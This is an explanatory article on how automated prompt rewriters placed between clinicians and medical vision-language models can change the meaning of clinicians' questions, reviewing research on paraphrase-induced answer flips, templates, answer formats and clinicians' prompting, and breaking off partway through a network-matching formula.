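# Automated rewriting of clinicians' questions into structured prompts for vision-language models: how it works and how it can change the question

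## What a prompt rewriter does between a clinician and an image model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and a text prompt and returns text, a label or a marked region of the image. In radiology, the image might be a chest X-ray and the prompt a question about it. Some medical imaging systems put a rewriter between the clinician and the VLM. The rewriter is a language model, or in simpler systems a fixed rule, that turns the clinician's question into a prompt the VLM handles better. Unless the system displays the rewritten prompt, the clinician sees only the VLM's answer to it.

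Few researchers have tested such rewriters with image models. Much of the relevant evidence comes from text-only models, and some comes from older research on how doctors ask questions.

### How the prompt reaches the model

In *Clinical AI in Radiology*, Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026) describe a common design in which an image encoder converts the picture into numerical features. A projection module maps those features into the same space as the model's representations of words, and a language model then processes picture and words together. Other designs encode image and text separately and join them later. Either way, the model receives only the image and the prompt. If the prompt leaves out that the patient had an operation three days ago, the answer cannot account for the operation unless the image shows signs of it.

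Even without a rewriter, a clinician's question usually reaches the model inside some standard text. *MedProb* (2026), a study of the internal representations of medical VLMs, lists the exact input for each model it covers. Some models receive a line describing them as a helpful medical assistant, then the image, then the question. Others receive only the image and the question, which is labeled "Question:". This standard text leaves the clinician's sentence intact, whereas a rewriter can replace it.

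One reason to automate the rewriting of clinicians' questions is their workload. In *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) advise against simply asking a language model what the treatment options for diabetes are. Their improved prompt gives the patient's age, heart disease, kidney function and drug intolerance, and names the guidelines to follow. That is a lot to type between patients. In *Multimodal Healthcare AI*, Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed hospital doctors a sketch of a radiology chatbot, and one replied, "I haven't got the time for it."

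Short, open requests can produce worse answers, at least from text models. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared three wordings of the same clinical requests across 30 language models, with the patient evidence held fixed. A broad, open-ended request lowered one of the study's scores in all 30 models compared with a focused request, by a median of 10.48 points. A detailed checklist raised the same score in 28 of them, though the median change was only 2.17 points. A rewriter lets the doctor type the short version and gives the model a more specific one.

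### One request, followed through the chain

Normally, a clinician requests an image, a radiographer takes it, and a radiologist writes a report for the clinician. Reports can take days, as Yildirim and colleagues note, and clinicians sometimes look at the image first. Intensive care doctors, for example, check an X-ray immediately to see whether a feeding tube is in the right place. A VLM could help clinicians before the report arrives.

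Suppose a doctor on a surgical ward opens a patient's new chest radiograph and types, "Day 3 after surgery, spiking fevers. Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?" The left base is the lowest part of the left lung. The doctor's two sentences together are the original question. The rewriter turns this into the rewritten prompt, "Is pneumonia present in this chest radiograph?" The VLM receives that prompt with the new radiograph and returns "No". The doctor's screen shows the "No" under the original question, where it means that the left base is no worse.

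The example is invented, but the rewritten prompt follows the wording used in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), which tested models with the question "Is [finding] present in this chest X-ray?" for each of thirteen findings. A rewriter that uses this form has to pick a finding. Fever after surgery makes pneumonia a reasonable pick, but the list also includes atelectasis (deflated lung tissue) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), either of which can make a lung base look worse.

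| Part of the question | Original question | Rewritten prompt | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Unnamed: whatever is abnormal at the left base | Pneumonia | No, a specific disease takes its place |
| Side and location | Left base | The whole radiograph | No |
| Comparison in time | Today against Tuesday | Today only | No |
| Clinical context | Day 3 after surgery, spiking fevers | None | Not as text, though it may have steered the choice of pneumonia |
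| Openness to other causes | Any cause of worsening counts | One disease counts | No |

The rewritten prompt keeps the body part and the yes/no form of the doctor's question. What was lost is hard to notice because a bare "No" fits both versions equally well. If the VLM had returned "No pneumonia", the doctor would at least have had a clue.

Working systems differ in how much of the question they discard. In *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025), a language model picks out organ and disease terms that could help with a question. For example, it picks "kidney" and "disease" for a question about whether the kidneys look abnormal. The prompt then directs the VLM to coloured areas of the image for those terms and repeats the user's question in full, so the VLM still has the original wording if the language model picks badly.

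*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, by contrast, describes a text-only system in which a language model condenses patients' long questions into clinical questions of under 15 words. The system's developers tried ten sets of instructions for this step. Two sets required word-for-word extraction and forbade even spelling corrections, to stop the model from over-correcting.

### When two wordings ask the same question

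We need a test for when two questions are the same before we can say that a rewriter has changed one. For *PSF-Med*, a collection of chest X-ray questions with reworded versions, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied a strict test, keeping a rewording only if a language model judged that it and the original would have the same yes/no answer for every possible chest X-ray.

That test works for questions about a single image. The answer to the surgical question also depends on the patient, since two patients with identical images today may have had quite different ones on Tuesday. So two wordings ask the same question if they would have the same correct answer for every possible image and patient. A different wording that passes this test is a paraphrase. Question drift is a change in meaning between the original question and the rewritten prompt.

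In the surgical example, the doctor's question and the rewritten one can have different answers. If the patient already had pneumonia on Tuesday and it is now clearing, the correct answer to the doctor's question is no, but the correct answer to the rewritten one is yes. If there is no infection but part of the left lower lung has deflated since Tuesday, the answers are reversed. If the patient has a fresh pneumonia at the left base, both answers are yes and nobody notices the difference. A rewriter can therefore look sound on a series of cases in which the two answers happen to match.

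People drift as well when they paraphrase. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, asked clinical trainees to reword one another's questions so that one answer would fit both versions. The researchers still needed names for three kinds of mismatch:

- **Inversion** turns a question into its negation: "Are the lower lung fields normal?" becomes a question about whether they show abnormal findings.
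- **Conversion** swaps an open question for a closed one, as when a request to describe the abnormalities becomes "Are the lesions ring-enhancing?"
- **Subsumption** means that one question contains the other. Whether the heart is visible in the image is a broader matter than whether it is visible on the left.

Inversion is the mildest of these because a system that tracks the negation can flip the answer back, but a yes or no about ring enhancement will never give the description somebody wanted. In the surgical example, losing "left base" is subsumption. Changing "any worse" to "pneumonia" fits none of the three categories, since neither question contains the other.

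The definition works only if the original question has a settled correct answer, and "any worse" may not have one. If two radiologists disagree about how much change counts, a borderline pair of images has no single answer for the rewrite to preserve.

### Three ways for the answer to go wrong

A wrong or misleading "No" on the doctor's screen can have three quite different origins.

The VLM may misread the image. Pneumonia is there to see, the prompt is about pneumonia, and the model returns "No" anyway.

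The VLM's answer may also change with wording that should not matter. Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of a model that answers "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" for the same image. They treat the two questions as equivalent, a pneumothorax being air between the lung and the chest wall. That is disputable, because "collapsed lung" is also a loose name for atelectasis, so replacing one term with the other could change the question.

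The VLM may also correctly answer a different question from the one the doctor asked. For example, if the doctor asked what had changed since Tuesday, it may correctly report that there is no pneumonia but leave out that the left lung base has lost volume.

A better image model would not correct errors introduced by the prompt rewriter. Even if the model never misread an image and gave the same answer to every paraphrase, the doctor whose patient has a deflated left lung base would still get "No". Better models may even make the problem worse, because doctors would have more reason to trust the answers. Ordinary accuracy testing also misses these errors if testers score each answer against the prompt the model received, because "No" is the correct answer to that prompt. Finding them requires comparing the rewritten prompt with the original question.

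A rewriter that puts every question into one familiar sentence form protects the VLM from odd wording, but forcing questions into that form can also change their meaning.

### How doctors phrase questions at work

How much a rewriter has to guess depends on what doctors ask. *Obstacles to answering doctors' questions about patient care with evidence* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2002) drew on 1101 questions from 103 family doctors in Iowa. An observer had asked the doctors after each consultation what questions had come up. The researchers then tried to answer 20 of the questions from the medical literature and recorded what got in their way. They listed 59 obstacles and singled out six as especially important. One was the difficulty of modifying the original question, which was "often vague and open to interpretation". The researchers did no formal frequency analysis and based their list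 mainly on those 20 questions, so "often" is their judgement.

Several of their obstacles also apply to rewriters with little change. A doctor may use a term that works less well for searching, such as "sciatica" rather than "low back pain". What the doctor really needs to know may get lost between the doctor and an intermediary such as a librarian, whose position a rewriter now occupies. And a useful change to the question often becomes apparent only once the search is under way. A rewriter that runs once, before the VLM has processed the image, can't adjust the question at that point as a librarian can.

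Ely and colleagues still often found it helpful to modify questions from the way the doctor had first put them. A later study, *Patient-Care Questions that Physicians Are Unable to Answer* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2007), explicitly recommends rephrasing. The doctors in that study failed to find answers to 237 of the 585 questions they pursued. One troublesome type was the "conditional" question, which adds a condition to a simple question, in the form "how to manage X, given Y." "Day 3 after surgery, spiking fevers" is such a condition. Deleting it makes the question easier to answer but may make the answer less useful for this patient.

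*Why Can't We Answer Our Questions?*, a 2001 editorial in *The Journal of Family Practice*, argues against tidying clinical questions. In its example, a doctor wants to know how to investigate a newborn whose umbilical cord has two vessels but who otherwise seems healthy. A neater question would be how common serious malformations are in such babies, but the doctor needs to know what to do with this baby. The editorial advises doctors to ask what they want to know rather than reshape the question to fit the evidence. Tidying a question is compatible with this advice as long as somebody checks that the easier question still serves the need behind the original.

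Doctors also rarely supply the parts that a fixed format calls for. Evidence-based medicine has long taught the PICO format (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome). *Analysis of clinical uncertainties by health professionals and patients* reports that few clinicians or patients used it when they wrote down an uncertainty about the treatment of schizophrenia, and that the elements were missing from many questions. A rewriter with these four fields to fill would have to leave some blank or make something up.

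All of that research concerns questions that doctors take to the literature, but requests for imaging have similar defects. *Structured request form in musculoskeletal radiology examinations (CONCERTO)* reports that radiologists complain of vague clinical questions, missing history and unclear acronyms. *Adequacy of Head CT Scan Request Form Completion for Non-trauma Neurological Cases* cites several meta-analyses in which the history improved human readers' diagnostic accuracy. A rewriter that deletes the history prevents a VLM from using it, though a particular VLM may not use it well anyway.

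Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 13 radiologists and other clinicians about mock-ups, so their answers about what they would ask an image model are speculative. Many of their requests concerned change and context, such as whether a rib fracture is old or new, or what is normal at a patient's age. A radiologist on the research team described a nodule that seems unchanged since the previous image but has grown 5 millimetres in two years. The answer can therefore depend on which earlier image is used for comparison, so a phrase like "than on Tuesday" is part of the question. Most of the clinicians' queries to text-only models in *MedArena* (2026) also concerned practical matters that depend on context, while a third asked for textbook medical knowledge.

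The questions that researchers collect for VLMs are different. In the dataset by Lau and colleagues, trainees wrote questions as if to a colleague, typically five to seven words long, and 36% of the unrestricted ones asked whether something was present. The instructions required each question to have only one correct answer and to be answerable from the image alone. The question from the surgical ward would have broken these rules because it needs a second image. The prompting gap is the difference between how clinicians word a question and the wording on which a model performs best. A rewriter can close it by changing the words, as with "sciatica", or by changing what the doctor asked.

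## Why the same clinical question gets different answers in different words

A VLM learns how words relate to images from the text in its training data. Much of that text comes from radiology reports and researchers' question sets, so it is more likely to resemble "There is no focal consolidation" than a question typed in a hurry on a ward. A radiologist knows that "big heart" and "cardiomegaly" name the same finding, but a model treats them alike only if its training linked both terms to the same appearance.

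### Training text and familiar wording

*How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?* (Wang, Liu and Arcucci, 2024) compared three chest X-ray models trained on different kinds of text: BioViL on sentences from radiology reports, MedKLIP on short descriptions of diseases, and KAD on bare disease names. These models score how well an image matches a piece of text rather than answer questions. For the study, GPT-4o described each disease in six styles, ranging from the name alone to a formal medical description. When the style differed from the one a model had trained on, its AUC fell by 10.17% on average. AUC measures how well a model ranks images with a disease above images without it. MedKLIP's AUC fell by 18.48% even with plain-English descriptions, the style closest to its own training text.

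Style may not account for all of that loss. The formal description of atelectasis, for example, places the collapse in the left lower lobe, so an X-ray with a collapse elsewhere fits it badly. Replacing the disease name with this description therefore narrows the question.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing or Guessing?*, argue that models are sensitive to wording because they have not tied different expressions firmly enough to the same medical concept, and because their training data encourage shortcuts based on sentence form. To test this, they built RoMed, a set of 144,000 questions about CT, MRI, X-ray and pathology images, by rewording existing questions at the level of the word, the sentence and the meaning. One version of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, did much worse on the reworded questions. On those derived from the dataset by Lau and colleagues, its recall on open questions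 fell from 51.6% to 26.5%, and its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 75.4% to 61.9%.

RoMed's rewordings are looser than strict paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote new answers along with the new questions, and the two versions were then checked for whether they drew on the same medical knowledge. Some of the drop may therefore come from questions that differed in meaning.

Adding reworded questions to the training data helped only slightly. A training method that also made the model's internal representations of a question and its rewordings more similar raised the two scores to 48.1% and 79.8%. Developers who control the VLM can thus reduce the prompting gap without a rewriter.

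### How often a paraphrase changes the answer

PSF-Med, the collection by Sadanandan and Behzadan, is the largest test of strict paraphrases. It contains 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Four in five of the questions ask whether a finding is present. GPT-4 reworded each question several times. A language model then checked that the meaning was the same, and 92,856 paraphrases passed, about 3.5 per question. The researchers gave each question and its paraphrases to nine models with the same image, and left out hedged responses such as "possibly".

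They define a flip as follows, where M(q) is model M's answer to question q and P(q) is the set of paraphrases of q:

Flip(M, q) = 1 if M(p) ≠ M(q) for at least one p in P(q), and 0 otherwise.

The flip rate per question is the average over all questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report a flip rate per paraphrase, which is the share of all paraphrases that get a different answer than the original question does. Their headline range of 3% to 37% is per paraphrase, from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM. The rates per question range from about 8% to 58%.

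| Model | US images, per paraphrase | US images, per question | Spanish images, per paraphrase | Spanish images, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 13.1% | 42.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 8.1% | 17.8% | 9.9% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | 35.9% | not reported | 58.2% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 55.1% | 27.0% | 58.0% |

For a rewriter, the rate per paraphrase is more relevant because it estimates how often one particular rewording changes the answer. The rate per question is closer to the situation of a department where many people ask the same thing in their own words. It grows with the number of rewordings tried. For MedGemma-4B, it was 12.4% among questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% among those with five.

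In the table, MedGemma-27B's per-question flip rate is the lower of its two rates. It should normally be the higher, because a single flip among several paraphrases is enough to count the whole question as flipped. The two measurements probably used different sets of questions. One of the per-question experiments covered 4,407 questions about the US images, but the finished collection has only 3,266. It is therefore unclear which of the two MedGemma models is more consistent.

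Some kinds of rewording change answers much more often than others. Swapping in a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", flipped 6–8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence flipped 10–15%. Changing how the question frames presence or absence, for example by asking about "any sign of" a finding instead of the finding itself, looks harmless but flipped 25–35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not specify which measure these figures use, but each question has roughly one paraphrase of each kind, so the two measures would give nearly the same results.

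The highest figures should be read with some caution. "Any sign of an effusion" arguably requires less evidence than "an effusion", so a faint shadow might justify a yes to the first and a no to the second. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that their check rejected 93.3% of paraphrases with negation patterns, but they count 16,714 of these among those they kept. Some of the flips in this group may be reasonable answers to slightly different questions.

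Even so, the ranking is awkward for anyone designing a rewriter, because turning "Any sign of fluid?" into "Is pleural effusion present?" changes both the term and the framing. Developers also can't easily list the dangerous questions in advance, because different models mostly flip on different ones. The average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07.

### Other images and stronger models

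Pathology models show the same instability. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models, one of them text-only, on multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, since about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A developer who compares only accuracy before and after adding a rewriter would miss these changes, even though some patients' answers could have gone from right to wrong.

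Text around the question can also change the answer. In the same study, SlideChat, the most consistent of the four models, changed a quarter of its answers when only the introductory sentence varied. Adding a line that assigned a role to another model, Qwen3-VL, significantly changed its accuracy. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling the answer options changed most models' answers about mammograms.

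Larger general-purpose models appear to be more consistent, at least on simple tasks. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray was normal, using four equivalent prompts in different clinical styles. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5 scored 0.753 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.762 in one experiment, and both scored about 0.95 in another with different prompts and inputs. Janus-Pro, an older open model, scored 0.046 and 0.240 in the two experiments. Sadanandan and Behzadan found per-paraphrase flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but tested them only on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models. Both are small models, and none of these studies covers the strongest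 models of late 2026.

*GreenRFM* (2026), which introduces a model for CT scans, reports limited sensitivity to wording. Across five pairs of prompts, such as "There is [disease]" against "There is no [disease]", the model's AUC never fell below 82.5%. This suggests that the model ranks scans fairly well under each wording, but AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. If a new wording lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same while some answers changed from yes to no.

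### Steady answers that do not come from the image

A low flip rate can also mean that the image has little influence on the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this by replacing the X-ray with a blank image for 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present. MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. MedGemma-27B also had the lower flip rate on these questions, 9.4% compared with 18.2%, apparently counted per question. When they substituted another patient's X-ray, MedGemma-27B changed 19.6% of its answers and MedGemma-4B changed 30.8%.

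They read this as a trade-off between steadiness and use of the image, but three models are weak evidence for a general trade-off. The third, CheXagent, flipped most often (28.1%) but kept more of its answers without the image than MedGemma-4B did (71.2%). The 85% figure is also hard to interpret alone. If "no" were the correct answer to 85% of the questions, a model that read every X-ray perfectly but answered "no" to every blank image would give the same answer with and without the image 85% of the time.

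In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a version of LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question it answered, whichever X-ray it received. It was correct on 59.7% of questions about whether a finding was present, because the finding was present in most cases. If it also answered "Yes" to paraphrases of these questions, its flip rate would be zero. Zhang and colleagues found that SlideChat answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the tissue slide and 74.41% without it.

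GPT-5's steadiness has a similar weakness. Restrepo and colleagues gave models an X-ray and text from the patient's record. Replacing the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.18, while replacing the X-ray reduced it only to 0.82. A model that takes its answer from the record is unlikely to change it when the question is reworded.

Training for consistency can produce this fault. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B solely to give matching answers to paraphrases, and it learned to answer "Yes" to everything. So they also rewarded correct answers, and the flip rate on a small set of 158 questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4% with no significant loss of accuracy. A developer who tunes a rewriter until the answers stop changing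 runs a similar risk, because the wordings that produce the steadiest answers may be those that make the model rely least on the image.

### Formal wording and the threshold for "yes"

Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked inside MedGemma-4B for the cause of the flips. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to something recognizable. They collected 158 clear flips and compared the model's activity on the original question with its activity on the paraphrase. One feature, number 3818 in the 17th of the model's 34 layers, was consistently among those that changed most.

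This feature seemed to track how formally a question was worded. It was strongly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" (312 units) and barely active for "Big heart?" (23 units). The word "evidence" was not the trigger, because "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" activated the feature at 342 units and "Any evidence of X here?" at only 68. When the feature was active, the model was less likely to answer yes.

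To find out whether the feature caused flips, the researchers removed its contribution and let the model finish its answer. In simplified form, the operation was:

patched activity = activity for the paraphrase − (change in feature 3818 × the feature's direction).

The model answers "yes" when its decision margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is positive. Removing the feature's contribution recovered 45% of the change in margin on average and completely reversed 23 of the 158 flips. In 43 cases it recovered less than a quarter of the change, so the feature is one cause among several. Setting the feature to zero for every question cut the flip rate per question from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Setting an unrelated feature to zero changed almost nothing.

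It is less certain that "register" is the right name for the feature. In their companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested it with more kinds of prompt on a single X-ray. The informal "Does this show pneumothorax?" raised it to 296 units, although the PSF-Med paper gives 0–50 for questions of that form. The formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" left it at 0. They concluded that the feature mainly separates questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Their main example fits neither explanation well, because its two questions both ask about presence and are similarly formal. "Is there pleural effusion?" left the feature at 0 and gave a margin of 8.75, a clear yes, while "Is pleural fluid present?" raised it to 268 and gave a margin of −0.625, a narrow no.

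The tendency has exceptions. Of the 158 flips, 94 went from yes to no and 64 from no to yes. In one case, the model answered "No" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "Yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

Still, a rewriter that only makes questions more formal could shift the balance between missed findings and false alarms. If formal wording lowers the margin by one unit on every image, any patient with a margin of 0.5 now gets a "No". That answer is a missed finding if the patient has a small pneumothorax, but it removes a false alarm if the patient is healthy. If there are equally many of both, accuracy does not change. The trade may suit a screening program with too many false alarms but be dangerous in an emergency department, where missing a pneumothorax can be fatal.

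This is an inference from Sadanandan and Behzadan's results, because they did not measure missed findings and false alarms separately. It also applies to their own remedy, a template that rewrites every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" Such wording strongly activates the feature, so the template may make MedGemma-4B's answers more consistent but less often positive.

### Answer formats, missed pneumonias and refusals

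McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) give figures in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* that can be used to calculate such a shift. They tested four small open models on recognizing brain tumors, pneumonia, skin cancer and a type of breast cancer, with 100 images for each task. They used six wordings, each with and without an instruction to answer in one word, which made 12 prompt formats and 19,200 responses in total.

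Half of the 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. MedGemma classified 56% of the X-rays correctly when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75% when their order was reversed, although the order doesn't change the question's meaning. Combined with the F1 scores in the same table, these percentages imply that the model found about 6 of the 50 pneumonias with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false alarms either way.

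The other wordings shifted the balance between detections and false alarms differently. The published scores imply that the model found 22 pneumonias with no false alarms when asked "Does this image contain pneumonia?", and 31 with 13 false alarms when asked "Is this image abnormal?" The accuracies, 72% and 68%, barely reflect this difference. The two questions differ in meaning, since a broken rib is abnormal but is not pneumonia. They had the same correct answers here only because every X-ray in the test showed either pneumonia or no abnormality.

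LLaVA-Med was correct on exactly 50% of the 100 X-rays with all six wordings, but its answers reversed when the question format changed. According to its F1 scores, it answered "no pneumonia" for every X-ray when it had to choose between options A and B, and "pneumonia" for every X-ray when asked whether the image showed pneumonia.

Wording also affects whether a model answers at all. Gemma, the general-purpose model on which MedGemma builds, refused to answer for 84% of the X-rays when asked directly whether they contained pneumonia. When the question listed the possible answers, it refused for 6% or 1%, depending on their order. Adding an instruction to answer in one word also had a large effect on some models. Averaged over all four tasks, it cut MedGemma's refusals from 38% to 1%, while correct answers rose from 36% to 68% and incorrect ones from 27% to 32%. Most of the added answers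 were right, but a rewriter that adds this instruction also prevents the model from expressing doubt, so the doctor cannot tell whether a "No" was confident or forced by the instruction.

Typos, shorthand and vague requests can also change a model's answers considerably. In *When Minor Edits Matter*, Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite questions about ultrasound images with these features, imitating routine clinical writing. They used it to find versions that would mislead the VLM, so the study shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often ordinary typing triggers it.

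### Clinicians who have to write for a model

If some wordings work better than others, clinicians could in principle learn to use them. Two studies of text-only systems suggest that this is difficult and takes time.

For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams. Together they designed Libretto, a system in which clinicians instruct a language model to extract facts from patients' notes. The teams attempted 14 tasks and ran into barriers in 12. Some barriers came from missing records or the need to combine several notes rather than from wording, so 12 of 14 is not a failure rate for prompt writing.

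Wording was still a problem in Libretto. Each instruction consisted of a prompt, a description of the fields to fill and some worked examples, which several clinicians found confusing. They preferred a button that had a language model write the whole instruction from a short request. This sometimes worked at once, but in one case the generated instruction produced over 300 results for a single patient, most of them redundant. Clinicians seldom made major edits to the generated text, even when it did not match what they wanted. One tried editing the prompt, found that the changes did not carry over to the fields and examples, and from then on used only the button.

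They also misjudged what would be easy. One researcher expected a patient's cancer stage to be simple to extract, but it was among the hardest items because specialists differ in how they describe stage and it can change over time. A person reading the chart resolves such ambiguities without noticing, and so may not think to mention them in a prompt.

Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed 20 clinicians at a children's rehabilitation center in Ontario. Ten of them had tried two language models that turned rough session notes into formal records. Some clinicians wrote their rough notes in full sentences, others used symbols, and a few relied on memory. Many did not trust the models with their usual notes and wrote a second, more polished set for the system. Some of these already resembled the finished record, so using the models often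 saved no time. One therapist said that anyone typing the information out "may as well just type it into SOAP format", the standard layout for such records.

A rewriter is meant to spare clinicians this extra work, but the models in Ontario also changed what the notes meant. One therapist complained that when a note described a child as anxious, the model would write that the child "has anxiety". This more clinical wording turns an observation into a diagnosis that the therapist was not allowed to make.

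## Turning a question into a template or a fixed set of fields

The most restrictive rewriters force every question into one of a few forms. A template is a fixed sentence with a blank, usually for the finding. A set of fields has separate entries for the task, the disease or organ, and the imaging method. Developers can test these forms with the image model in advance, which they can't do with every sentence a doctor might type. However, the rewriter drops any part of the question that doesn't fit the form.

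### One sentence with a blank

Sadanandan and Behzadan tried the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" on MedGemma-4B. A simple rule fills in the template without a language model. It searches the question for 14 findings and their common synonyms, then puts the finding's standard name in the blank. "Can you see any signs of fluid buildup?" becomes "Is pleural effusion present in this chest radiograph?", and "Big heart?" becomes the same sentence with "cardiomegaly". When the rule finds no match, which happened in 12% of cases, the VLM receives the original question.

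The template reduced flips on both US and Spanish images with little apparent loss of accuracy. The researchers also combined it with their other remedy, which sets the model's internal feature 3818 to zero.

| Method | Flips, US images | Accuracy, US images | Flips, Spanish images | Accuracy, Spanish images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
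| Template and feature 3818 at zero | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

The flip rates are per question. If we take them at face value, the template reduced the number of questions with a flip by about 140 and added about 26 wrong answers across the 4,407 questions about US images. It barely changed how much the model relied on the image. When the X-ray was replaced with another patient's, the model changed 30.2% of its answers with the template and 30.8% without it.

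The model ran without randomness, so the same image and prompt should always produce the same answer. A template that recognized every wording would have eliminated flips, because it would have turned a question and all its paraphrases into one prompt. Assuming that the rule processed the paraphrases too, nearly all the remaining flips must come from questions for which it produced more than one prompt, because it missed a synonym or matched it to a different finding. The fall from 15.6% to 12.4% is therefore a better measure of the dictionary than of how well MedGemma-4B handles the template.

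Some of the dictionary's entries are debatable. It always turns the ambiguous "collapsed lung" into pneumothorax, and "fluid buildup" into pleural effusion, although the latter phrase could also mean fluid within the lung tissue. These fixed substitutions make the answers more consistent, but they don't help a doctor who meant the other condition. The flip rate can't detect this problem, because changing the meaning of every paraphrase in the same way produces no flips.

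Sadanandan and Behzadan report template results only for MedGemma-4B, a small model. Their laboratory, saillab (2026), tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the hardest yes/no questions in the collection. Both changed their answers on 8–10% of paraphrases, so a template might help them too.

### Questions that do not fit the template

About a fifth of the questions in the full PSF-Med collection ask something other than whether a finding is present. In a smaller version of 19,748 questions, which Sadanandan and Behzadan describe alongside the template experiment, half do. Of all the questions in that version, 20% ask what abnormality the image shows, 15% ask where something is, 10% ask about the view and 5% ask how severe a finding is.

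Questions about location and severity usually name a finding, so the rule as described would convert them. "Where is the effusion?" would become "Is pleural effusion present in this chest radiograph?" An answer of "Yes" would not tell the clinician which side the effusion is on.

It is unclear how often this happened in the experiment. Questions about the view or about abnormalities in general seldom name a finding. They make up 30% of the smaller version, but the rule left only 12% of cases unchanged. The researchers may have excluded many of these questions, or the rule may have converted some it should have left alone. In its later, cleaned-up test set, saillab counts only 1,539 questions about US images as true yes/no questions, which suggests that many of the original 4,407 were of other kinds.

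The accuracy figures may have a more serious problem. In its notes on the newer tests, saillab (2026) reports that earlier scripts had set every reference answer to "yes", but it does not specify whether those scripts also scored the template experiment. If they did, the "accuracy" of 78.2% is the share of questions that MedGemma-4B answered "yes", and the template slightly reduced that share. The small loss of accuracy would then not be evidence that the template is nearly harmless.

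Even for yes/no questions, the template has no place for the side, size or age of a finding, for a comparison with an earlier image, or for the patient's history. The doctor on the surgical ward who asked, "Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?" named no finding, so the rule would probably leave the question unchanged and the VLM would receive the doctor's own words. If the doctor had asked more precisely whether the *effusion* at the left base was any worse than on Tuesday, the rule would have recognized the finding and discarded the rest, including the side and the comparison.

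### Filling in fields to choose a network

Sobhan, Mahmud and Zami (2025), in *MedPrompt*, use a language model to fill in several fields instead of one blank. The system uses these fields to select a small image network that does a single job, such as recognizing tuberculosis on a chest X-ray or outlining the lungs. That network receives only the image. Because the fields never go to a VLM, the system is evidence about how well a language model can fill them in, but not about how a VLM responds to them.

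It works in four steps:

1. The system collects the names of the available networks, which follow a pattern such as "Cls_TB_Chest X-ray" for a network that classifies chest X-rays by whether they show tuberculosis. From these names it compiles lists of possible targets and imaging methods.
2. Llama 4, a language model with ten worked examples in its instructions, splits the request into tasks. For each task it fills in the intent (classifying the image or outlining a region), the target (a disease or organ), the imaging method if the request names one, and any condition that depends on another task.
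3. The system matches the targets and methods to its lists. A dictionary covers common variants, such as "tuberculosis" for "tb", and the language model handles rarer ones, such as the old name "phthisis".
4. The system scores the networks against each task and selects the best match if its score is above 1.6.

One test request asks the system to check for viral pneumonia and, if it finds any, to outline the lungs so that somebody can quantify the severity. Under the rules above, the completed form would look roughly like this:

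| Field | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Classify | Outline |
| Target | Viral pneumonia | Lungs |
| Imaging method | Not stated | Not stated |
| Condition | None | Only if task 1 is positive |

The form has no field for the purpose of the request. The system outlines the lungs, but the outline does not measure how severe the pneumonia is.

### What the matching score lets through

The score for a network is:

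S = I + 1.5 × t + 1.0 × m

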